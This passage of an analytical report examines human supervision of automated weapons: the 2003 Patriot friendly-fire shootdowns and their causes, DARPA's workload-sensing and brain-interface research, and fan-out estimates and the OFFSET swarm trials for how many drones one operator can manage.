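|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Labelled hostile | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Labelled friendly | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real. An operator who hears that the machine is 99 per cent accurate may assume that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real.

A nine per cent chance that an alarm is a real enemy is well above the 0.1 per cent threshold for a defence in a nuclear war, so firing at every alarm would be sensible under Safeguard's conditions. With the same classifier, it would not be sensible where a mistaken shot is as bad as a missed enemy, because the threshold is then 50 per cent.

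After one alarm, the odds are about 10 to 1 against the track being hostile, so the crew needs more evidence before firing. To make the track more likely hostile than friendly, a second piece of evidence must be more than 10 times as common with hostile tracks as with friendly ones. For the crew to be 90 per cent sure, it must be about 90 times as common. A second classifier with the same accuracy would be enough if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it used the same radar data and similar rules, it would probably repeat the first one's errors and add little information.

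As on the Gettysburg, a track's failure to answer an electronic challenge is weak evidence that it is hostile when the identification equipment is unreliable. If half of friendly aircraft fail to answer, and missiles never answer, silence raises the chance that the track is hostile only from 9 to about 17 per cent. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the coded military challenge, had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, so a crew should have given silence little weight.

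Another unit's track of the Tornado, a schedule of returning flights or a call from the Air Force would have given the Patriot crew useful independent evidence. The crew could also have asked whether Iraq had any aircraft in the air that could have launched an anti-radiation missile. The board recommended "safe return corridors", agreed routes home that would let a crew treat a track's position as evidence. For the F/A-18, the best check would have been a radar at another location, which should also have detected a real ballistic missile but probably not a ghost track produced by neighbouring Patriot radars.

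In the actual war, nine of the eleven engagements (82 per cent) were against real missiles, so the system did much better than in this example. The public record does not show how much of this was due to the classifier and how much to crews who ignored false alarms. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often, which suggests that mistakes were much more common than launches.

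### What was to blame

General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, suspected that the operators' attention had lapsed. In 2004 he asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory called its study the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley, who led it, agrees that people cannot stay alert indefinitely while nothing happens.

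Neither shootdown looks much like a lapse of attention. In laboratory vigilance tests, people fail by missing a signal, whereas both Patriot crews noticed one and acted on it. Long, dull watches may have made them slower to understand what they were seeing, though nothing in the public accounts shows this.

Blind trust is a better explanation for the Tornado shootdown. Hawley describes a Patriot culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and left little room for judgement, and it considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue that a crew has positive control of a weapon only if it reasons its way to the decision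 to fire. By this definition, even in semi-automatic mode, a crew lacks positive control if it authorises a shot because the computer recommends it.

By the time of the F/A-18 incident, though, commanders no longer trusted the system without question, or they would not have put the launchers on standby. The director did not mean to fire, so his order was not an act of blind trust either. He lacked a working knowledge of how the two settings combined. Rote training explains this better than trust does, because drills teach the usual sequence of steps and the standby arrangement was new.

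Hawley also explains the shootdowns more generally, borrowing the design researcher Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems that are too automated to keep people involved but too unreliable to leave alone. This describes both shootdowns well, but it would fit almost any accident with a partly automated machine, and it does not explain why these two happened in those weeks and on those batteries.

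The Defense Science Board put more weight on identification and communications. It said it was not surprised that the Mode IV identification equipment failed, since it had done badly in many exercises, but was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share their tracks, which left a battery "very much alone". Even the battery's link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

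Faulty identification clearly contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, because a correct reply should have marked the aircraft as friendly. It is a much less convincing explanation for the loss of the F/A-18. Better equipment on that aircraft would have had no effect on a false track elsewhere in the sky, where there was no aircraft to reply. Better communications might have helped in both cases, but only if the Patriot crew had time to use them. A crew with 10 seconds to act would have needed the information already on the screen.

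The board's third criticism was that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. This criticism resembles Hawley's complaint about Safeguard and also explains why the mistake took so long to show. In 1991 the Army could see how well automatic mode worked against Scuds, but it had no comparable way to count the friendly aircraft that the system nearly targeted.

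Ding points to an earlier cause, the way the military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because designers produce awkward controls, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late to redesign it.

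In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not hurried because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on Aegis in the 1970s, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the Vincennes's crew had no such display. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

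Ding's argument is strong on the Tornado. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet the fault remained and crews did not learn about it. But the Army had the test results and also failed to pass on the warning, which it could have done without new software. The Army also chose to rely on a mode that its original guidance had told crews to avoid. Commanders in the field introduced the standby arrangement within days of the first shootdown. A contractor who had worked closely with crews might have designed a safer way to hold fire, but it is hard to blame the original requirements for something commanders improvised nineteen years after the system entered service.

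Ding's success story also involved a task quite different from air defence. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, an Air Force software team worked directly with users to fix an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours. This shows how quickly software can improve when developers hear from users, but a missile crew would still have to trust the revised version, perhaps without having practised on it.

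He also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. For the Tornado, this is plausible if the Patriot crew had 10 seconds, but less so if it had a minute. It does not apply to the F/A-18, where an experienced director who remembered the mode would have given a different order.

### The Army and the Navy

The 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis by CSET, a research centre in Washington, stressed how differently the Army and Navy use similar technology. The Army's own response to the shootdowns is some of the best evidence that this difference matters. In 2006 it tested a new fire coordination centre for Patriot battalions, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, to avoid leaving engagements to two people in a van. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley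 and Mares, 2007) also recommended lessons that the Navy had drawn after the Vincennes: crews need deep technical knowledge to understand a situation, practice in adapting when routines do not fit, and training as a team as well as individually.

But these lessons did not stop the Gettysburg's crew from firing at two friendly jets in 2024. The two systems also differ in more than doctrine, since a cruiser has many more people to watch its screens than a Patriot battery does. The comparison is good evidence that organisations can reduce the danger, but it does not show that the Navy had solved the problem.

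Neither service's record meets Hawley's ideal, which he takes from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. They studied "high-reliability organisations", groups that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these groups stay alert to small signs of trouble and expect their systems to fail. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had never met this standard. He admits that it is hard to maintain, and that groups which manage it often come into conflict with the larger organisations around them. It may not spread easily to nearby units either, since the Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier when it shot down a friendly jet.

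### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to get that approval, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, and crews did not launch again. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

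The Army later replaced the standby arrangement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent to each engagement while the launchers stay ready. Weapon Safe does what commanders wanted from standby in 2003, and it would have made the director's order harmless. It also means that an operator must again make a decision during engagements that may last seconds.

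Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley's team also tried a course built on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases while an expert corrects them. He reports good results with soldiers from an operational unit. Units could then buy the training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team thought was more important.

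The 2006 test was meant to check new software and the fire coordination centre, but the unit arrived badly trained, and crews made mistakes like those of 2003. The poor training makes it impossible to tell how much the new equipment could have helped. The Pentagon's head of operational testing also saw a training problem after a later test, which he said required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley thinks the Army also moves people between jobs too often for many of them to acquire that expertise.

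The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed in 2019 knew the danger of accepting the computer's recommendation to fire. Most said the Army had warned them about it so often that they would not accept a recommendation automatically. The most experienced were less sure, and thought crews could still rely on the system too much in other ways. Some soldiers dismissed the danger of losing track of the system's mode because training covered it. Others thought it could lead to another fratricide, and the F/A-18 shootdown gave them good reason to worry.

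The researchers recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, including the later effects of each setting, and teaching them early how the crew fits into the larger chain of command. They wanted evaluators to measure the crew's reasoning as well as whether it hit the missile and spared the friendly aircraft. A crew can get the right result in an exercise by following the computer, so the result alone may hide poor reasoning.

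Vigilance was harder to teach. Operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, but they rarely watch a screen for that long at home, so most get their first real practice in the field.

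## DARPA's attempts to raise the operator's limits, since 2002

In April 2002, a year before the Patriot shootdowns, DARPA wrote in *A Compendium of DARPA Programs* (DARPA, 2002) that "the human is becoming the weakest link in Defense systems." Analysts in the 1950s had also seen people as the weak link, but they treated the resulting loss as fixed. DARPA thought biology and computing could reduce it, a more radical proposal than better training.

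The sentence opens a passage on "enhancing human performance" that gives no evidence for the claim. The passage names only physical limits: lack of sleep and "other human physiological limitations". It describes planned research on the brain and behaviour, for people who operate complex equipment as well as for individual soldiers, but does not mention attention or memory. Another DARPA programme, Augmented Cognition, dealt with both, and with stress.

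DARPA set out to keep soldiers working for up to seven days without sleep. Researchers were to try magnetic brain stimulation, diet, exercise and new drugs. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told Congress that the soldiers should suffer no harm and take none of the existing stimulants, according to Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks to create supersoldiers*. American pilots already took amphetamines on long missions. In 2002 two pilots who had taken them bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan near the end of a ten-hour flight, killing four. The article presents this as a danger of the drugs, though the long flight could also have impaired the pilots' judgement.

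Even complete success would not have removed the vigilance decrement, which sets in long before people need sleep. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) describes an Air Force study in which service members watched small aircraft symbols on a screen. Their accuracy fell by about 5 per cent with each extra ten minutes, and after 40 minutes it was 85 per cent of its starting level.

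### Measuring mental load

Augmented Cognition began in 2001, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Its manager, Lieutenant Commander Dylan Schmorrow, an experimental psychologist, described the goal in Avionics' *Q&A Lt. Cmdr. Dylan Schmorrow* (2005) as computers that adapt to their user's mental state. An ordinary console sends messages at the same pace whether the operator is bored or struggling. Schmorrow wanted a console that could detect the difference and adjust.

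The process starts with electrodes on the scalp that record the brain's electrical activity, a camera that measures the pupils (which widen when people think harder), and other sensors that record heartbeat and sweating. Some teams also shone near-infrared light into the head to track activity in particular brain areas.

Software then turns these readings into an estimate of mental load. Boeing's team, for example, trained a neural network to recognise the readings that went with high and low workload on a particular task. Another program combines the estimate with information about the task, such as the number of jobs waiting, and uses rules to decide whether the operator needs help.

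When the operator's load was too high, each system changed how it presented information. Lockheed Martin's delayed less urgent messages until the load fell. Boeing's laid a fog over the map so that aircraft and targets stood out. DaimlerChrysler's, which was tested on drivers, presented information by sound when the driver's eyes were busy and on a screen when the driver's ears were busy. Once the load dropped, the presentation returned to normal.

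### The missile and drone tests

In the programme's first phase, researchers compared 20 measures of mental load on a simulated warship task. DARPA then had four industry teams build complete systems and set targets for how much each should improve performance. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006), in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*, called the results "an unqualified success". Two of the four tests involved weapons operators.

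| | Lockheed Martin | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated job | Redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight | Controlling 12 armed drones |
| Participants | 12 company employees, none of them expert missile operators | 3 engineers from Boeing and the Air Force |
| Main measure | New targets dealt with, weighted by difficulty | Bombs on target |
| DARPA's goal | 500% improvement | 100% improvement |
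| Claimed result | 642% improvement | 241% improvement |

In the Lockheed Martin test, participants looked after several missiles at once. When a new target appeared, they had to work out which missiles could reach it in time and redirect one, two or three of them. They also answered questions in a chat window and had to remember which missile was going where when the video display failed. (The summary gives 15 participants, but the detailed results and statistics use 12.)

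Boeing's participants attacked an enemy's air defences and dealt with faults in their own aircraft. Plans for the real drones called for one operator to control four. The programme wanted one person to do the work of three, so Boeing gave each participant 12 drones. In both tests, participants did the job with and without the system's help.

The percentages are hard to interpret. Six more hits with help is a 600 per cent improvement for an operator who hit one target without it, but a 60 per cent improvement for one who hit 10. Morrison and colleagues also describe Boeing's result as an increase of nearly two and a half times, but a 241 per cent increase would mean almost three and a half times as many hits. They may have meant that the score rose to 241 per cent of its earlier level, a gain of 141 per cent.

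Boeing's sample was also tiny. The statistics are based on six paired comparisons, so each engineer probably contributed two, and results from the same person are not independent. Boeing refined its system over a series of experiments and reported only a subset of the data. Lockheed Martin's evidence is better. If its system had no effect, a difference as large as the one measured would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. But the participants were Lockheed Martin employees, and real missile operators might have gained less because they already had ways of coping.

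### Whether the sensors made the difference

Both tests compared the complete system with no help, so neither shows that the sensors contributed anything. Lockheed Martin's system held back messages while people were redirecting missiles, and almost anyone does better at a difficult task without interruptions. To find out whether the sensors mattered, the researchers needed to give participants the same help all the time, or at random moments, and compare the scores. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that in several cases they could not tell whether people did better because help came at the right moment or because they had more automation and a better display.

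Honeywell tested infantry aids that included a vibrating belt to guide soldiers to their destination. Its team found the belt useful but warned that soldiers who used such aids continuously would learn less about their surroundings. This is a good reason to switch an aid off when people can manage without it. The switch does not have to rely on brain signals, because a computer can count the tasks waiting on a console without any electrodes. Boeing used this count to check whether its sensors had detected overload correctly. The sensors would be most useful when two operators have the same queue but one is exhausted, but the tests had little opportunity to study fatigue.

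Switching the help off can also overload the operator. Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow (2005), in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*, point out that assistance changes the load the sensors measure. Suppose an operator is overloaded by ten tasks and the computer takes over six. The measured load falls, so the computer hands the six tasks back and the operator is overloaded again, perhaps in the middle of an attack. To avoid this, the software has to estimate how hard the whole job would be without help.

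The timing would be even tighter in air defence. Lockheed Martin's system classified the operator's load in half a second but took five seconds to change the display. In the earlier example of a ship facing a missile at 900 metres a second, the crew had 11 seconds to decide, and nearly half of that would pass before the display changed.

Someone must also decide in advance which messages can wait. On the Vincennes, one officer's warning of a possible airliner came amid a stream of urgent reports about an F-14. A system that ranked messages by how threatening they sounded might have delayed the most important one. A rule that always put contrary evidence first would have been safer and would not have needed a sensor.

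### From the laboratory to the field

The equipment was far from ready for use at a working console in 2006. According to Morrison and colleagues, fitting the sensors took about an hour per session, and calibration took 10 to 45 minutes per run. Preset filters for the brain signals missed the relevant frequencies in about one participant in five. The signals also seemed to drift after 40 minutes to three hours, so the software might need resetting during a watch. A Patriot operator on deployment may work for 12 hours or more.

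Lockheed Martin (2006) said in August that it expected to demonstrate a prototype later that year that would let operators launch and track 25 per cent more missiles or drones without making more errors. This measure differs from the 642 per cent figure, but it gives a more realistic idea of what a customer might notice. That gain would let four operators do the work of five, which is useful but well short of one person doing the work of three.

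The four teams tested different tasks with different equipment, so their successes do not replicate one another. The Army had been developing the technology only for operations, but later moved towards using the sensors to collect information during training, according to AFCEA. Instructors could compare the sensor data with a video of the exercise. Henry Girolamo, who managed the work for an Army research centre, said that before anyone deployed the technology, experts had to decide whether the information was good enough to change how commanders communicated with their team leaders. The equipment takes an hour to fit, and training is a sensible use for it because a late or mistaken reading there does not put lives at risk.

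### Commands from the brain

Augmented Cognition still relied on operators working the controls by hand, but DARPA was also trying to let them control machines directly with brain signals. By 2003 its Brain Machine Interfaces programme had paid for experiments at Duke University in which researchers placed 100 hair-like sensors in an owl monkey's brain, Government Executive reports. The monkey moved a joystick, and signals from its brain moved two robotic arms, one of them 600 miles away. In a later experiment, a macaque learned to steer a cursor without moving its arm.

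DARPA has since reported similar results with surgical implants. In 2015 it announced that a paralysed woman had flown a simulated F-35 fighter using electrodes in her brain, and in 2018 that a paralysed man had directed several simulated aircraft. But few healthy soldiers would accept brain surgery just for a better way to control aircraft.

In 2018 DARPA therefore launched Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3, to develop brain interfaces for able-bodied service members. Its stated uses included controlling uncrewed aircraft and active cyber defence, which means finding and countering intruders during a network attack. The device had to read signals from the brain and send them into it at 16 separate points in a block of tissue about 2.5 millimetres across, within 50 milliseconds. DARPA funded six teams in 2019. Some worked entirely from outside the head, while others planned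 to put tiny particles into the brain without surgery and communicate with them using magnetic fields or other means.

The published results were early steps, far from letting a soldier steer a drone. In 2022 a team led by Rice University used magnetic fields to make genetically modified fruit flies spread their wings in less than a second. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory described an optical system that detects the tiny movements of brain tissue as neurons fire. The most capable interfaces for people still needed surgery. By 2025 Neuralink had implanted its device in about a dozen people with severe paralysis.

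Engineers compare such interfaces with hand controls by measuring how many bits of information a person can convey per second with each. A person who correctly picks one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. In *High-speed spelling with a noninvasive brain–computer interface* (2015), Chen and colleagues showed people 40 characters that flickered at slightly different rates, and scalp electrodes detected which one each person was looking at. The fastest person selected one character a second, or 5.3 bits per second. In 2024 Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for its first patient, who was still trying to beat the scores the company's engineers achieved with an ordinary mouse. A typist at 40 words a minute makes about 200 keystrokes a minute, which is nearly 18 bits per second if each keystroke is a choice among 40 keys.

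Typing is therefore still faster, but the difference would hardly matter for supervising drones that fly themselves. An order that assigns one of 20 tasks to one of 12 drones contains about 8 bits, which would take about a second and a half to send at the flickering display's rate and half a second at the typist's. The operator will usually spend much longer deciding which order to give.

### What a faster interface leaves untouched

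Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds to deal with a suspicious track: 1.5 seconds to read the display, 8 to work out what the track is and 0.5 to press a button. An interface that halved the reading time and removed the button press would cut the total to 8.75 seconds. Even if reading also took no time, the operator would still need 8 seconds.

These numbers are invented, but the crews of the Stark and the Vincennes also made their errors in judging what they saw, not in entering commands. A brain interface would only have sent the Patriot director's mistaken order sooner in the F/A-18 shootdown.

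The best argument for Augmented Cognition is that reading a display and judging it are not really separate, because a clearer display can lead to a better judgement. But the Navy's experimental displays of the 1990s achieved something similar on an ordinary screen. The benefit came from choosing the right information, and a faster connection to the brain would not determine which information to show.

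A direct connection also removes a small safeguard, since people can think about firing without moving their hands. An interface has to distinguish an intention to fire from a thought about firing. If it misread 1 command in 100, an operator who gave 100 commands an hour would average one error an hour. For a weapon, designers would probably add a confirmation step, which would use up much of the time saved.

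### The case for upgrading people

The strongest argument for this research is that soldiers already do jobs at the edge of what people can bear, and an army that will ask this of them anyway should at least try to make it easier. Bielitzki's *Enhancing Human Performance*, a text from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, describes soldiers who are mostly 18 to 24 years old and have to stay alert, recall their training under threat and carry 85 to 110 pounds over rough ground.

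Supporters can also point out that planners have wrongly expected technology to make human skill unimportant before. In the 1960s, as Herr recounts, the American services believed that air-to-air missiles had made dogfighting obsolete. They largely stopped teaching it and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, they lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force responded by improving its missiles and aircraft, while the Navy set up TOPGUN, a school to give pilots realistic practice. Between 1970 and 1973, the Navy shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force did no better than before.

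The services also differed in their aircraft and missions, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it still supports keeping skilled people in the system. The Navy improved through training, as RAND's crews had in the 1950s, so the example is a stronger argument for training pilots than for connecting them to machines.

Herr's predictions about computers have also proved poor. He wrote in 2015 that image recognition could not effectively pick out a traffic light from a moving car, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. A mistaken forecast about missiles is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those that people will always be needed.

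### Consent and welfare

A soldier may find it hard to refuse an experimental device when the request comes through the chain of command. American law generally requires informed consent for Pentagon-funded research, but during the 1991 Gulf War regulators let the Pentagon waive consent for some protective treatments they had not approved for that use. Defenders of augmentation can reply that armies already require vaccinations and issue uncomfortable equipment. That argument is reasonable for a cap with sensors that comes off at the end of a shift, but much weaker for anything that stays in the brain after a soldier leaves the service.

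In Defense One's *Engineering Humans for War*, Michael Goldblatt, who ran the Defense Sciences Office until 2004, questioned how a chip that helps control a person's thoughts differs from a cochlear implant that helps a deaf person hear. One difference is that a deaf patient chooses the implant for their own benefit, while a soldier would receive the chip because it served the mission. Defence scientists had warned in 2008 that an enemy might use brain technology to guide or control a person remotely. Asked about such dangers, Goldblatt said that everything has unintended consequences, which leaves open who should bear them.

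Steven Wax, a later head of the same office, told Government Executive that DARPA mainly wanted to maintain the abilities soldiers arrived with, and that it weighed ethical concerns when choosing projects. Maintaining abilities would justify treating exhaustion, for example, but it is hard to reconcile with Goldblatt's stated aim of soldiers with no "physical, physiological, or cognitive limitation". Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wanted Congress to consider whether it had the information and staff to scrutinise such programmes.

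Workload sensors raise a more immediate privacy question. DaimlerChrysler's team planned to have its system report the mental state of a vehicle's crew. A commander could use such reports to relieve an exhausted operator, but also to decide who deserves promotion. Operators who feared the second use would have a reason to resist the sensors or fool them, so the rules on who sees the data would affect how well the system worked.

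Morrison and colleagues list reducing staff among the programme's goals, with one person doing the job of three. If a force uses the technology that way, the operator will be as busy as before, with fewer colleagues to catch mistakes. The operator also depends on the sensors, and Lockheed Martin's system lost much of its performance if a single one failed. If an operator can handle four drones alone and 12 with help, a loose electrode mid-mission could leave eight drones without adequate supervision.

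## One operator and a hundred vehicles: from the OFFSET trials to the drone programmes of 2026

In DARPA's Augmented Cognition tests, Boeing gave one person 12 drones and tried to help that person cope. One operator can also handle more vehicles if each vehicle needs less attention. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle before performance suffers, helps estimate how far this approach can go. Simple estimates of fan-out are often a dozen or fewer, but a team in a later DARPA programme reported in 2023 that one person had supervised a hundred robots. The two figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of work.

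### Calculating fan-out

The calculation uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to restore its performance, including working out what is wrong.

Suppose that a drone can run by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The operator deals with one drone and leaves it alone. During its 90 seconds the operator can deal with six more, and then the first needs help again. One person can therefore look after seven drones:

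fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7

Olsen and Wood made a similar estimate, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), by dividing the time a robot runs by itself by the time it needs from a person. The formula's authors had ground robots in mind. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones and objected that it assumes a perfect operator who never keeps a vehicle waiting. They added a wait time (WT). If each drone in the example also waits 15 seconds for attention, one person can look after only four:

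fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 90 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 4

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but the formula already counts that as interaction time.

Cummings and Mitchell studied these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each operator supervised four drones that flew planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in some versions, armed and fired the weapons by hand. Once the researchers included waiting time, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, it fell by 36 per cent. A force that had planned on 12 drones per operator would have to reduce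 that to about four with the larger reduction or seven with the smaller one. The simulation always had four drones, so any figure above four is a prediction from the model, not an observation.

The corrected formula counts every second a drone waits as time the operator is occupied. This is fair when a drone waits because nobody has noticed it, since the operator isn't helping any other drone in the meantime. It is less fair when drones queue, because an operator who keeps one waiting while fixing another is still doing useful work. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a cautious upper limit rather than a prediction.

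A different rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seven drones would keep the operator in the example busy all the time, because seven interactions of 15 seconds fill the 105-second cycle. Five would take up 71 per cent of the operator's time, and four 57 per cent.

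Researchers still use fan-out to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to help choose how many inspection drones to give each operator. In pilot studies, a drone needed its operator about once every 263 seconds. A manual takeover after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could handle about seven drones. The study then used fleets of 5, 10 and 15. This is a sensible use of the formula, because the experiment can test its estimate of where trouble might start.

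### What an average leaves out

The formula uses average times and assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If radio jamming disrupts all seven drones in the example at once, the operator needs 15 seconds for each and the last one waits 90 seconds. The average neglect time could be unchanged, but a drone that can't safely wait a minute and a half may crash.

Switching between drones also takes time. After planning a route for one drone, an operator has to remember where the next one is and what it was doing. If this adds 5 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from seven to five, even if no drone has to queue for the operator's attention.

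Loss of situation awareness is harder to put into a formula because it can result from having too much or too little to do. Wait time may also change as the operator takes on more vehicles. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. If adding a fifth drone raises the waits from 15 to 30 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of three, so the extra drone has reduced the number that the operator can look after properly.

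Experiments have produced a wide range of answers to how many vehicles one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* reports that in Olsen and Wood's study, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought that this point depended heavily on the task, so it would be a mistake to treat eight as a fixed human limit.

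### Commands for groups

The formula assumes that the operator deals with vehicles one at a time, but a single command, called a play, can set a whole group to work. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the computer scientist Julie Adams compares the operator to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play the team already knows and adjusts it to the weather and the other side's defence. The operator might choose "surveil", point to a building and leave the software to select suitable drones and plan their routes.

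Suppose a play takes 30 seconds to prepare and sends out 20 drones, or 1.5 seconds of the operator's time per drone. If the drones can run by themselves for 90 seconds, the original formula gives a fan-out of 61. If the same play could send out 40 drones with no extra effort, the fan-out would be 121. The formula still limits the operator to four groups (90 / 30 + 1), but it no longer gives a useful limit on the number of drones in each.

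This works only if individual drones rarely need help. If each of a hundred drones needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention every ten minutes, they create 25 minutes of work every ten minutes, and no play can fix that. If each needs help once an hour, the same 25 minutes are spread over an hour and one person can manage. Adams says in her interview that large swarms become manageable when the machines can recover from problems by themselves, so that the person does not have to step in even once every ten minutes.

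### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA tested this idea in its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which began in 2017 and held six field exercises in mock towns where the Army trains for urban fighting. The goal was a swarm of up to 250 ground and air robots that could work across about ten city blocks for three hours or more. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They belonged to the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, one of two teams building swarms.

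The robots were small wheeled vehicles and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags, which stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and clues to the location of a high-value target. When a robot read a tag, it looked up the tag's meaning in a table. It could then "neutralise" an enemy with a short-range radio signal, unless the enemy neutralised the robot first.

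The operator, called the swarm commander, worked in a room without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had prepared a mission plan with many plays, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. The commander could then issue further plays in response to what the robots found. The software usually chose which robots to send, and a drone with a low battery could request a replacement and fly home without involving the commander.

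Two people took turns as commander. Both were developers of the system who had worked on it since the programme began and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The exercise shifts lasted one to three and a half hours. Adams and colleagues recorded data from 12 shifts, four of which were held in a hotel conference room with simulated robots because of rain.

The "hundred" also includes simulated robots. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, a single commander sent out 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 virtual ones, and the total for the two-hour shift reached 103. That total counts the different robots sent out over the whole shift. It does not show that all 103 were working at once, since the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The virtual robots were easier to manage because they could not get stuck behind one another, as the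 real ones often did.

Two days later the team put 140 real robots in the launch area and added 50 virtual ones, but two commanders shared them and sent out 110. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says the team deployed up to 250 at once, which is more than the paper supports for any shift in the final exercise. Even so, the paper records that one person got more than 70 real robots moving in a cluttered town in a little over half an hour, about ten times the number in the simple fan-out example.

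### How hard the commanders worked

Like the Augmented Cognition teams, Adams and colleagues estimated mental load from sensors, but their system only recorded it, without changing the display. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

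The software classed the commanders as overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1 per cent. (The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates.) That amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The software never classed them as underloaded.

These figures are less reliable than they look because some of the data behind them were not measured. The commander's job was mostly visual, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. This average could not rise when the display became crowded, so the software may have missed some overload. It also raised the lowest estimates, which makes the absence of underload less convincing. The noise meter failed for most of the exercise, and the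 team replaced its missing readings with random values from a realistic range. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the visual estimate is a limitation.

If the number of robots were the main cause of overload, the largest swarms should have produced the most of it. They did not.

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
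| 13th | 74 real, 20 virtual | 2.2% |
| 16th | 91 real, 30 virtual | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | 81 real for the final half-hour; up to 125 virtual earlier | 6.1% |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | 140 real, 50 virtual, with two commanders | None for the one commander measured |

The highest share came from a shift with only 26 robots, all simulated. The two commanders, the missions and the missing sensor readings differed, so it is unwise to compare the rows closely, but workload does not appear to have risen steadily with the size of the swarm. This fits the argument for plays. In her interview, Adams says that workload rose while a commander prepared a play and dropped once the robots had received it, and that starting a ready-made mission plan hardly changed workload.

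### When the group commands broke down

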